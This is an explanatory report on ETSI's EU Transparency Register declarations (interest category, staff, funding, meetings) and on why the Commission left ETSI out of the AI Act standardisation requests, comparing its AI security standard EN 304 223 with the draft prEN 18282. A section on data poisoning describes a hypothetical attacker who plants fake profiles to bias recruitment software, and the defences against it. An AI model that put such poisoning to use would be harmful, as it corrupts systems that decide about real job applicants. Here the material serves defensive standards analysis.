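# ETSI's EU Transparency Register entry and its role in AI Act standardisation

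## What ETSI is and how a European standard gains legal effect

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a non-profit association in France that writes technical standards for telecommunications and other digital technologies. It is one of three organisations whose standards the European Union recognises. It is also listed in the EU Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that seek to influence EU law and policy. ETSI's recognition and its register entry are both relevant to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, because the Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

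ETSI dates from 1988 and is based in Sophia Antipolis, in southern France. According to its *About us* page as of 2026, it has over 950 members in more than 60 countries and has published over 60,000 standards, including those for GSM, the digital mobile phone system, and for 5G. A General Assembly sets the association's direction and elects a Board, and a Secretariat under a Director-General handles daily business. More than 60 technical groups do the drafting. Technical Committees produce standards for a particular field. Industry Specification Groups address newer industry needs and also admit non-members.

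ETSI members take part in this work directly, so a chipmaker or telephone operator that joins can send its own engineers to a committee. The other two recognised organisations are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrotechnology. Their members are national standards bodies and committees, and experts take part through them. The same applies to JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to draft AI standards. According to the European Commission, anyone who wants to join JTC 21 must apply through a national standardisation body, which for a German software company is DIN.

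The contrast is weaker for formal European standards. ETSI's *The role we have in Europe* says that national organisations run the public enquiry on ETSI's drafts and submit their countries' votes. ETSI also has four partner organisations that receive EU money to represent groups with fewer resources than large companies: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small firms. EU law requires all three standards organisations to make it easier for such groups to take part.

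### From a law to a cited standard

The EU has relied on standards in this way since 1985, when it adopted the New Approach. Legislation under this approach contains only "essential requirements" and standards supply the technical details, as the Commission recalled in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The AI Act follows the same approach for high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the requirements for these systems, which cover risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

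*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets the general rules for making these standards. It lists CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the only European standardisation organisations (ESOs). A European standard is any standard that an ESO adopts. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to help apply an EU law. Getting from the law to a harmonised standard with legal effect takes six steps.

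1. The Commission adopts a standardisation request, a decision that asks one or more ESOs for particular standards by a set deadline. Beforehand it has to consult the ESOs and the EU-funded stakeholder organisations, and a committee of member-state representatives examines the draft decision.
2. The ESO has one month to accept or refuse. Since an amendment of 2022, only representatives of national standardisation bodies may take that decision, a restriction that matters most at ETSI, where companies are members in their own right.
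3. A technical committee drafts the standard by consensus. Commission officials may attend, and several sit in on JTC 21 as "European Counsellors". They point out problems of quality or of fit with the Act, but they do not write the text.
4. National bodies hold a public enquiry on the draft and then vote. Once the ESO has adopted and published a harmonised standard, national bodies must withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.
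5. The Commission assesses the result, checking it with the ESO against the original request and, on its own account, against the requirements of the law.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This is the citation, and the standard's special legal effect begins here.

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard that it thinks falls short of the law. The Commission may then refuse to cite the standard, cite it with restrictions, or withdraw a citation it has already made.

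The first AI Act standard to complete the whole process was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must run. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The standard had changed little in law by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared that it "changes everything". Companies could buy and follow it, but they could not rely on it for any legal presumption until the October citation.

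The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, almost three and a half years before that citation. The Joint Research Centre was already reporting delays in 2024, when committees struggled to agree on which new standards to start and what each should cover. The Commission addressed both the 2023 request and its 2025 replacement to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI.

### What a cited standard gives a provider

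The legal effect of citation is a presumption of conformity. For AI, this rests on Article 40(1) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page reproduces. A high-risk system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Conforming to a standard on logging therefore creates no presumption that a provider's training data meet the Act's requirements. Each cited AI standard is to carry an annex that matches its clauses to the provisions of the Act, so that readers can see what it covers.

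The presumption can be rebutted, but according to the Commission it shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. Using the standard is also voluntary. Regulation 1025/2012 defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and this remains true after citation, even though the EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. A provider may meet the Act's requirements by another method if it can show that the method works.

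A hypothetical firm of thirty people in Ghent that sells software for ranking job applicants shows why this matters. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the firm will have to meet the full set of requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One of the requirements concerns the data used to train the software. The Act puts heavy emphasis on whether such data are representative, correct and complete, but it does not specify how the firm should measure these qualities in a collection of old job applications.

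Suppose first that the Official Journal cites a standard on data quality. Under the standard's procedure, the firm must compare the age and sex of the people in its training data with those of actual applicants, test whether the software ranks any group worse without good reason, and keep the results. The firm does this. Two years later, a rejected 58-year-old applicant complains, and an inspector arrives. The firm shows that it followed the standard, so the inspector must start by presuming that the data met the requirements the standard covers. The inspector can still find a breach, but has to produce evidence for it.

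Without the citation, the firm would face the same law, deadline and complaint, but it would have to decide for itself what "representative" means for job applicants, choose its own tests and defend them to an inspector who may have chosen differently. It could turn to an international standard, but these may not fit. The Commission finds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard for managing AI within an organisation, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. Following a European standard that is still awaiting citation would be sensible, and probably good evidence of care, but it would not give the firm a presumption of conformity. A large company with a legal department could handle this uncertainty more easily than a thirty-person firm in Ghent.

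When a firm follows a cited standard, a committee has already settled much of what the firm would otherwise have to argue about with the inspector. If the committee had asked for little more than a written data policy, compliance would be cheap and the 58-year-old applicant would gain almost nothing. If it had asked for measured results for each group of applicants, the firm's costs would rise, but the standard would protect the applicant. The Joint Research Centre describes a similar choice in its brief: existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act have to deal with risks to individuals.

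The Commission's assessment limits the drafters' freedom. The Commission can decline to cite a weak text, and a document that offers only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. The committee still has plenty of discretion within these limits, so it matters who sits on it and for whom they work.

### The Transparency Register

Drafting a standard shapes how an EU law works in practice. Organisations also try to shape the law itself, and the Transparency Register is meant to make those efforts visible. Parliament and the Commission launched the joint register in 2011 and revised its rules in 2014. An interinstitutional agreement of 20 May 2021, in force since that July, extended it to the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

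Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, registration is still voluntary, but the institutions refuse certain kinds of access to anyone who has not registered, a rule the guidelines call conditionality. An organisation must register if it wants to meet a Commissioner, for example, but not if it only publishes position papers. The agreement's title is less precise and calls the register "mandatory". *Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a review from the law faculty of the University of Barcelona, takes the title literally and says that registration used to be voluntary and is now compulsory.

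The rules apply to "interest representatives", meaning any person or organisation that tries to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. They typically do this by meeting officials, replying to consultations, running public campaigns and publishing position papers. The rules apply regardless of legal form or size, so they cover non-profit associations as well as companies. Public authorities and intergovernmental organisations are exempt.

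Some exemptions depend on the activity rather than the organisation, and two of them are relevant to a standards body. Answering an EU institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise does not count as interest representation, and neither do submissions under an EU grant agreement. ETSI's reply to a Commission request for data on radio interference would therefore be exempt, but a letter to members of Parliament about how they should amend Regulation 1025/2012 would count as interest representation.

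Commissioners and the members of their private offices may meet interest representatives only if they are on the Transparency Register. Parliament requires registration for long-term access passes, for speaking at its committees' public hearings and for taking part in its intergroups, which are informal groupings of members around a theme. The Commission can appoint interest representatives to its expert groups only if they are registered. Registration does not confer official approval. ETSI's standing as an ESO comes entirely from Regulation 1025/2012, and ETSI would keep that standing if it left the register.

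In return, registrants disclose their goals, the EU laws and policies they target, their memberships and members, the number of people who do the work, and financial data. They also choose one of three descriptions of the interests they represent:

- their own interests or the collective interests of their members, where those members include profit-making entities;
- the interests of clients;
- no commercial interests.

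The choice determines which financial figures the public sees. An organisation in the first group estimates what it spends on influencing the EU. An intermediary with clients reports its revenue from that work, and an organisation without commercial interests reports its budget and sources of funding. Under the guidelines, a registrant that fits more than one description should choose the one that matches its principal activity and not rely on legal status alone.

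The registrant supplies almost all of this information itself. The register's Secretariat screens new applications, monitors quality and can remove an organisation that breaks the rules, but the registrant is responsible for accuracy. The Commission's systems automatically add some information, including meetings with Commissioners, their offices and directors-general.

### The questions in dispute

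That choice of description is awkward for ETSI. It is a non-profit association, and EU law requires the standards it drafts for the Commission to take account of the public interest, but many of its members are companies with products to sell. People reading the same entry can therefore disagree about what kind of interest ETSI represents when it deals with the EU institutions.

ETSI has the same legal recognition as CEN and CENELEC and has published its own standards on AI security, but the Commission has left it out of both requests for AI Act standards. Whether ETSI should be drafting these standards is an open question. Its direct membership can be seen as a source of technical expertise or as a reason for caution.

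The widest dispute is about whether industry has too much say in European AI standards, whichever organisation drafts them. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC disclose who sits on JTC 21 or whose interests its members represent, and that big technology companies dominate the committee. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later the Ombudsman published a request that the Commission do more to make the process transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

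## What ETSI declares in the Transparency Register

ETSI joined the Transparency Register on 9 March 2015 under the number 474710916419-15. The declarations below come from its entry as of 26 April 2024, republished on the LobbyFacts page *European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)*. Registrants have to update their entries every year, so ETSI may have changed some declarations since.

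ETSI registered itself in the category "Non-governmental organisations, platforms and networks and similar" and declared that it "Does not represent commercial interests". The category has no practical effect, since the EU Transparency Register guidelines use it only for description and statistics. The declaration on interests does have consequences, and it is the part of the entry most open to challenge.

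### Staff and policy files

ETSI declared five people who work on influencing EU policy. One does this full time, one for 75% of working hours, one for 50% and two for 25% each, which makes 2.75 full-time equivalents. This total is approximate because registrants round each person's time to the nearest option on the form (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). For comparison, ETSI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) gives a Secretariat of 129 people.

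ETSI added a note that technical staff sometimes join discussions with the Commission about standardisation requests. It is unclear whether the five include these staff. Nobody from ETSI held a Parliament access pass in April 2024, although one representative had held passes in 2015–16 and from 2017 to 2020. ETSI gave Sophia Antipolis as the address of both its head office and its EU office.

ETSI named only one law in full as a target, Regulation 1025/2012, with its 2022 amendment. Otherwise it listed fields of work, including radio, mobile communications, cybersecurity, quantum security, electronic identification and the Internet of Things. It also mentioned its contributions to the Rolling Plan, the Commission's programme for standards in information technology. ETSI wrote that it deals with the Commission, Parliament and Council on all of these.

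Neither AI nor the AI Act appears in the April 2024 copy. This is weak evidence that ETSI had no contact with the institutions about the Act, because the entry is vague about legislation in general. Under the guidelines, registrants should give the titles of specific initiatives rather than broad policy areas, but ETSI mostly listed broad areas. It also did not name the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, although it accepted a standardisation request for that law in March 2025, according to its yearly report to the Commission (ETSI, 2025).

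ETSI was following AI legislation by December 2022, when it published a white paper on its AI activities and "forthcoming EU legislation". But a white paper on technical work is not necessarily an attempt to influence a law, so ETSI may have had nothing on the AI Act it needed to declare. It may also have added the Act to its register entry in a later update.

### Where the money comes from

ETSI declared a budget of €25 million for 2022. Membership fees supplied €18.7 million, or 74.8%, and the Commission supplied €2.65 million, or 10.6%. ETSI also listed two EU grants of €900,000 each. These are almost certainly part of the Commission's €2.65 million, because ETSI's accounts for 2022 show a total income of only €2.655 million from the Commission and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Counting the grants separately would raise EU funding to €4.45 million, or 17.8% of the budget.

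The repetition probably comes from the form. Registrants enter every contribution above 10% of their budget in one field and every EU grant towards their operating costs in another, so money from the Commission can appear in both. One of the €900,000 grants may be the Commission's part of ETSI's operating grant for 2022, which was worth at most €950,000 including EFTA's share.

The entry also says that members and partners provide 80% of ETSI's funding, although the declared fees of €18.7 million come to about 75%. The 80% probably combines two amounts in ETSI's accounts. The declared fees are the amount before credit notes, which reduce what members owe. After credit notes, members contributed €17.855 million, or 71.1% of an income of €25.113 million. ETSI's partners in 3GPP, the global partnership that writes specifications for mobile networks, paid another €2.205 million, or 8.8%, which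 brings the total to 79.9%.

ETSI's *Annual Report 2024* gives a newer breakdown, for an income of €27.163 million.

| Source of ETSI's income | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| EU funding (with EFTA in 2022) | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| 3GPP partners | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| Other, including other 3GPP income | 9.5% | 9.6% |

The EU's share nearly halved in two years, while the members' share barely changed. EU funding may have recovered since. The grant agreements ETSI signed in 2025 include €400,000 from the Commission for operating costs and €2.2 million for specific standardisation projects, although ETSI may receive that money over several years.

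The entry names none of the companies that pay ETSI. The rules require a registrant to name a contributor only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the budget, which for ETSI in 2022 meant more than €2.5 million. ETSI had 938 members at the end of that year, and their average contribution before credit notes was about €20,000. The 3GPP partners' combined payment was also below 10% of the budget.

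In the April 2024 copy of ETSI's entry, the field for member organisations reads "None declared". Under the guidelines, registrants should list their members there or link to a public list. Without this information, the entry shows that fees provide three quarters of ETSI's budget, but not who pays them.

### Meetings and expert groups

The entry shows seven high-level meetings with the Commission. The first took place three weeks before ETSI registered.

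| Date | Commission participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2015 | Vice-President Andrus Ansip and an adviser | Digital Single Market strategy and standardisation |
| 19 September 2018 | Lowri Evans, Director-General | How the European standardisation system works |
| 6 November 2019 | Timo Pesonen, acting Director-General | Priorities for standardisation, with CEN and CENELEC |
| 1 July 2020 | Kerstin Jorna, Director-General | The role of standardisation in general |
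| 31 August 2020 | Kerstin Jorna | "SEP", continuing the July discussion |
| 25 January 2022 | An adviser to Commissioner Thierry Breton | The European standardisation system |
| 14 February 2022 | Kerstin Jorna | Standardisation strategy and a "Legal Amendment" |

None of these meetings has AI as its subject. All three Directors-General headed the department for the internal market and industry, which is responsible for standardisation policy. The "Legal Amendment" was presumably the change to Regulation 1025/2012 that the Commission announced that month.

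Of the meetings listed, the one on 31 August 2020 has the clearest connection to commercial interests. In ETSI's field, SEP stands for standard-essential patent. If a standard requires a patented technique, every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a licence from the patent's owner. ETSI keeps a public database of patents that their owners have declared essential, or potentially essential, to its standards. Some ETSI members earn money from such patents and others have to pay to use them, so EU policy on the subject affects them directly. The meeting list does not show what ETSI argued.

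LobbyFacts warns that the list covers only meetings since November 2014 with Commissioners, members of their private offices and Directors-General. Meetings with more junior officials may have taken place, but the Commission did not routinely publish them. This is a serious gap for a standards body, because the officials who discuss standardisation requests with ETSI's technical staff probably rank well below Director-General. Some of these discussions may also fall under the exemption for direct requests for expertise. ETSI therefore had at least seven contacts with the Commission, and could have had far more.

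ETSI's seats on Commission expert groups probably give it more regular access. The entry lists eight groups, with ETSI a member of five and an observer in three. They cover subjects such as standardisation policy, radio equipment, radio spectrum, electrical safety and smart grids. ETSI is also an observer on the Committee on Standards, where national officials examine draft standardisation requests. CEN and CENELEC are observers there too.

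The Commission's systems automatically add the expert groups to the entry, with a label for each. ETSI's label includes "Industry" for six of the eight groups. It is "Other" for the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation and "Academia/Research" for a group on emergency calls from cars. "Industry" is an odd description of an organisation that has declared no commercial interests, but the labels are too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion.

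### Does ETSI represent commercial interests?

ETSI has a reasonable case for its answer. It is a not-for-profit association under the French law of 1901, and EU law gives it a public task that it shares with only two other European standardisation organisations (ESOs). When the Commission funds the development of European standards, it can treat ETSI as part of the system. The executive agency that manages these grants named the three ESOs in advance as the beneficiaries in a call for proposals (EISMEA, 2022). Anyone can download ETSI's standards for free. Its members include the four EU-funded stakeholder organisations, which pay a reduced fee of €2,100 a year and have full voting rights.

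Under the guidelines, an organisation that promotes its own interests counts as non-commercial if its principal purpose or field of activity is non-commercial. ETSI could argue that it approaches the EU institutions about its own role in European standardisation. The law it named and most of the meetings it listed support this.

The opposing case starts from an example in the EU Transparency Register guidelines, which treat a not-for-profit association as representing commercial interests if it represents the collective interests of profit-making businesses. If ETSI promotes its members' collective interests, at least half of those members must work mainly in non-commercial fields for it to call itself non-commercial.

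ETSI would struggle to meet that condition. At the end of 2022, universities and researchers made up 13% of its members, and small and very small firms made up 22%. To reach half, public authorities, standards bodies and other non-commercial organisations would have to make up another 37%, outnumbering the larger companies in the remaining 65%. This seems unlikely, though only a full breakdown of the membership could rule it out.

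The answer therefore depends on whose interests ETSI promotes when it deals with the EU institutions. Its recent practice offers some evidence that it promotes its members' interests. ETSI's report for 2025 describes a new task force through which it consults all interested members before responding to policy documents and consultations, especially those from the Commission. Every company in ETSI can take part, as can the four EU-funded organisations.

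The two sets of interests often overlap. One of the 2026 aims in *One year on*, ETSI's account of its policy work in 2025, is to work with the Commission to reduce delays in citing standards. Faster citation would make ETSI more useful as an institution and would help a manufacturer that wants a presumption of conformity for its next product.

The label looks doubtful on this evidence. Most members are probably companies, members provide over 70% of ETSI's income, and ETSI consults them on the positions it takes. But registrants are meant to choose a label based on their principal activity, and ETSI's is writing standards, which none of the three options describes well.

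CEN and CENELEC have the same public task, but should find it easier to meet the condition about members. Their members, which also take the final decisions, are national bodies from 34 countries, not companies. The register's condition applies to an organisation's members and not to the people on its committees, so a standards body could rely on industry experts as heavily as ETSI does and still meet it.

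ETSI declares itself non-commercial, and since 20 September 2021 such organisations have not had to estimate what they spend on influencing the EU. The "None declared" beside ETSI's lobbying costs therefore does not mean that it spent nothing. By contrast, Europacable, a trade association that co-operates with CENELEC, registered as promoting its own or its members' interests. It declared costs of €500,000 to €599,999 for 2022, according to LobbyFacts.

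The accounts allow a rough estimate of ETSI's own spending. Under the guidelines, organisations that must report costs count the pay of the people involved and a proportional share of office expenses. In 2022 ETSI spent €14.7 million on Secretariat staff, or about €114,000 for each of its 129 people. At that average, 2.75 full-time posts would cost about €313,000. Adding a proportional share of the Secretariat's €5 million in other costs would bring the total to roughly €420,000. The real figure could be higher if policy staff earn more than the average, or if the count leaves out the technical staff who talk to the Commission. Even so, it would be a very small part of the €25 million budget that ETSI has to publish.

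## ETSI's AI security standards and its place outside the AI Act request

ETSI has worked on AI security since October 2019, when it set up the Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI). The founding members were BT, Telefónica, Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2020 the group published a "problem statement" on how attackers can exploit machine learning. Later reports covered defences, deepfakes and the security of training data.

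An Industry Specification Group such as ISG SAI can publish reports and specifications, but only a Technical Committee can produce a European standard. ETSI made such a standard possible in 2023, when it replaced ISG SAI with a Technical Committee, TC SAI.

### From a UK code to a European standard

TC SAI's best-known text first appeared in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the work built on two UK government documents, the NCSC's guidelines for secure AI development and a code of practice on the cyber security of AI. The standard's definition of "end-users" still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code" without identifying it.

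ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full text of EN 304 223, groups 13 principles into five phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, mostly for developers, the organisations that run AI systems and whoever controls the data. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. By that test, 49 provisions contain at least one requirement and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

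The standard covers AI systems of every risk level, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build purely for research. ETSI's companion documents give worked examples, such as a hospital chatbot and a fraud detector like those banks use, and methods for checking conformity.

### Data poisoning under the standard and under the Act

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants malicious examples in a model's training data. Suppose the recruitment-software firm in Ghent adds public career profiles from the web to its training data. An attacker has posted thousands of fake profiles in which graduates of one private college always have outstanding careers, and the software learns to favour that college.

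Provision 5.2.4-2 of EN 304 223 requires the firm to document how it obtained its public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses them. The standard also recommends recording the web address of each page and the time of collection. If a researcher later publishes the addresses of the fake profiles, the firm can search its records to see whether it used them. The provision mainly helps trace an attack afterwards, because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

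Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. Records of web addresses would help the Ghent firm with some of this, but they would not keep the fake profiles out. Other provisions of EN 304 223 cover some of what the records do not.

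| Measure in Article 15(5) | Closest provision in EN 304 223 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Check and clean data when designing the model | Required |
| Detect | Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour | Recommended |
| Respond | Keep and test an incident management plan | Required |
| Resolve | Keep and test a recovery plan | Required |
| Resolve | Be able to restore a known good state | Recommended |
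| Control | Monitor the system's performance over time | Recommended |

A firm that did everything in the table would have a respectable answer for an inspector, but one that met only the requirements could still be weak on detection, which matters most once fake profiles have got through.

The two texts also differ on how much risk is acceptable. EN 304 223 lets the organisation running a system take cost and its own "corporate risk tolerance" into account when choosing controls. The Act is concerned with the health, safety and rights of other people, such as a job applicant whom the poisoned software ranks too low. They have no say in the company's risk tolerance, so it cannot determine how much risk is acceptable under the Act.

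JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, follows the Act much more closely. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a clause on data poisoning with separate parts on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, and a later clause on testing a system's resistance to poisoning. Its definition of poisoning is wider than ETSI's and includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use another measure if they justify it in their technical documentation.

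### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

A provider that follows EN 304 223 gets no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. ETSI did not draft the standard in response to a Commission request under the Act, so it is not a harmonised standard for that law. It also lacks the required annex matching its clauses to the Act, and it lists the Act only as a background reference. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), as updated on 21 October 2026, reports only one cited standard, which covers quality management.

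ETSI's publicity could mislead readers on this point. *A world first* links European-standard status to "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act" and to lower compliance costs. Following the standard may well save a firm work, but the firm would still have to make its own case that it meets Article 15.

In the same article, ETSI points to TR 104 065, a technical report that maps the Act against ETSI's work to find gaps that ETSI could fill. The mapping can help a provider find relevant ETSI documents, but it lacks the legal weight of the annex to a harmonised standard because the Commission does not assess technical reports for citation.

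### How the requests treat ETSI

Press reports from 2022 describe an early draft of the AI request that was addressed to all three European standardisation organisations. By 5 December 2022 the Commission had dropped ETSI from the addressees. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) names only CEN and CENELEC, despite its title.

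The draft acknowledged that ETSI had "specific expertise on certain matters, such as security", and it required CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI while planning. They were to explore what ETSI could contribute to the cybersecurity standard, to the security aspects of the other standards and to any specifications for particular kinds of AI system. If the three could not agree, CEN and CENELEC had to explain why in their work programme. CEN and CENELEC remained responsible for the standards with or without agreement.

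The Commission adopted the first request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023 and replaced it with C(2025)3871 on 23 June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) confirms that both went only to CEN and CENELEC. Reports that ETSI also received the AI Act request are wrong, but the mistake is understandable given the title of the 2022 draft and the wording of the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The FAQ describes harmonised standards as the work of "CEN-CENELEC and ETSI", which is true of EU law in general.

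Under the 2025 request, the new standards must take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate" in the same areas as in the 2022 draft, and also in procedures for testing and validating high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC must "endeavour" to set up ways of cooperating with ETSI, and their reports to the Commission must describe how they have used its work. This leaves them a lot of discretion, since they can decide that a particular ETSI document is not appropriate.

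prEN 18282 shows little sign of borrowing directly from ETSI. The draft takes its definition of data poisoning from an international draft, ISO/IEC 27090, and many of its other definitions from EU law or ISO/IEC 27000. It has no normative references (documents that a user must apply to comply), so any ETSI text could appear only as background. The draft and EN 304 223 define "inference" identically, but both probably took the definition from the international AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989.

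Experts may still have carried ideas between the committees. ETSI lists members of JTC 21 among the contributors to EN 304 223, which covers many of the same attacks as the AI Act standard. This is evidence of contact, but it is not enough to conclude that ETSI shaped the AI Act standard.

### The case for leaving ETSI out

The Commission has not published a reason for dropping ETSI. The 2022 draft records only that CEN and CENELEC considered the work within their competence. In December 2022, press reports attributed the decision to concern about the influence of US and Chinese companies in ETSI. The draft is consistent with this explanation, since it lists the EU's "digital sovereignty" among its objectives and requires CEN and CENELEC to report undue interference. But it does not connect either point with ETSI or any country.

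In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. ETSI's committees look for consensus, but if they have to vote, a company's number of votes depends on its fee class, which rises with its turnover in the sector. A large equipment maker can therefore have many times as many votes as a consumer organisation. A proposal passes with 71% of the weighted votes cast.

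EN 304 223 offers only slight evidence of company influence. Six of its 25 background references are to frameworks from US companies: Amazon, Cisco, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and IBM (jointly with the World Economic Forum). Ten are to documents from public agencies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, and none are to documents from Chinese companies. However, a reference list doesn't reliably show who argued for what in a committee.

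The EU changed the voting rules soon after the December draft through Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which was adopted on 14 December 2022 and has applied since July 2023. Only national standardisation bodies can now decide whether to accept or refuse a Commission request, start work on the requested standards, and adopt, revise or withdraw them. A company with a large block of ETSI votes can no longer use it for those decisions.

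This answers much of the objection about votes, but companies can still send their engineers directly to the committee that writes the draft. National delegates who receive a finished text can reject it but would find it harder to rewrite. Anyone worried about company influence on the wording still has a reason to prefer CEN and CENELEC, at least if national delegations filter that influence.

Another, more ordinary argument for leaving ETSI out is that cybersecurity, where its expertise is strongest, is only one of the ten areas in the AI request. The others include data quality, human oversight and risk management, and the Commission wanted expertise in fundamental rights for all of them. JTC 21 had existed since 2021, and adding a third organisation would have meant more coordination on a project that soon ran late.

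### The case for including it

The best evidence for ETSI is how the Commission handled a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act. In February 2025 it requested standards for that act from all three ESOs, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The request covers more than 30 standards, for products such as routers, browsers and password managers. Four months later the Commission left ETSI out of the new AI request.

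Concern about foreign companies therefore cannot fully explain the 2025 decision, since those companies have at least as much at stake in rules for browsers and routers. Continuity is a better explanation, because CEN and CENELEC were already two years into the AI work and the Commission kept the scope of the standards unchanged. The reported concern remains plausible for 2022, when the Commission was choosing the addressees for the first time.

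Some of ETSI's work may also reach the AI standards indirectly, through the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the 2025 AI request, CEN and CENELEC must take "due account" of that law's security requirements when they write the AI cybersecurity standard, and ETSI is helping to work out the technical detail of the same requirements.

Supporters of ETSI can also point to its procedure. The approval round for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national bodies approved the standard. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard. Slovenia did so within a month, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

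Cost matters less, but it still matters to a firm of thirty people. ETSI's standard is free to download, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German edition of the prEN 18282 draft from €149.80. This difference may shrink, because the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards in 2024, and the Commission acknowledges that people may request access to the AI ones.

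ETSI was also quicker, taking eight months to turn its specification into a European standard. But it started from a finished UK code, and its 16-page standard did not have to satisfy a Commission request. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft is more than three times as long and must include criteria that an assessor can verify. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence that ETSI would have delivered the AI Act standards sooner.

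On balance, ETSI had a good claim to a share of the work on the cybersecurity standard, but a much weaker claim to the other nine areas. Since 2023 the voting rules have not been a convincing reason to refuse it that share. The Commission could have made ETSI an addressee for cybersecurity alone, with national delegates taking the formal decisions.

### The delayed timetable

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for the AI standards in April 2025. The replacement request gave them until 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks after it was adopted, and they missed that deadline too.

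In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on the drafts before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote and save any comments for the next version of the standard.

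Skipping the vote saves time, but a consumer group could point out a real flaw during the enquiry and still see the text go forward unchanged, to be corrected in a later edition. Skipping it also weakens one argument for preferring CEN and CENELEC to ETSI, because national bodies may now get only one formal round on an AI Act standard, much as they did on EN 304 223.

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The cybersecurity draft had reached public enquiry only that summer, with comments open in Germany until 15 July. On 21 October, European Parliament Research still described all the remaining standards as under development.

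EU lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The December 2027 deadline for the Ghent firm also covers uses such as credit scoring and border control. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research dates the Omnibus to 29 May 2026, but the legislative text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision.

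The AI request expires on 28 February 2027. If some standards are unfinished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, and could reconsider ETSI's role. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers of those models can follow a voluntary code of practice, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

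## Whether industry has too much influence on European AI standards

Companies supply many of the people who draft AI standards at ETSI and in JTC 21. Critics argue that this gives companies too much say over rules that should protect the public. Their evidence may not apply to ETSI, because it concerns JTC 21, the committee that drafts the standards for the AI Act.

### The critics' case

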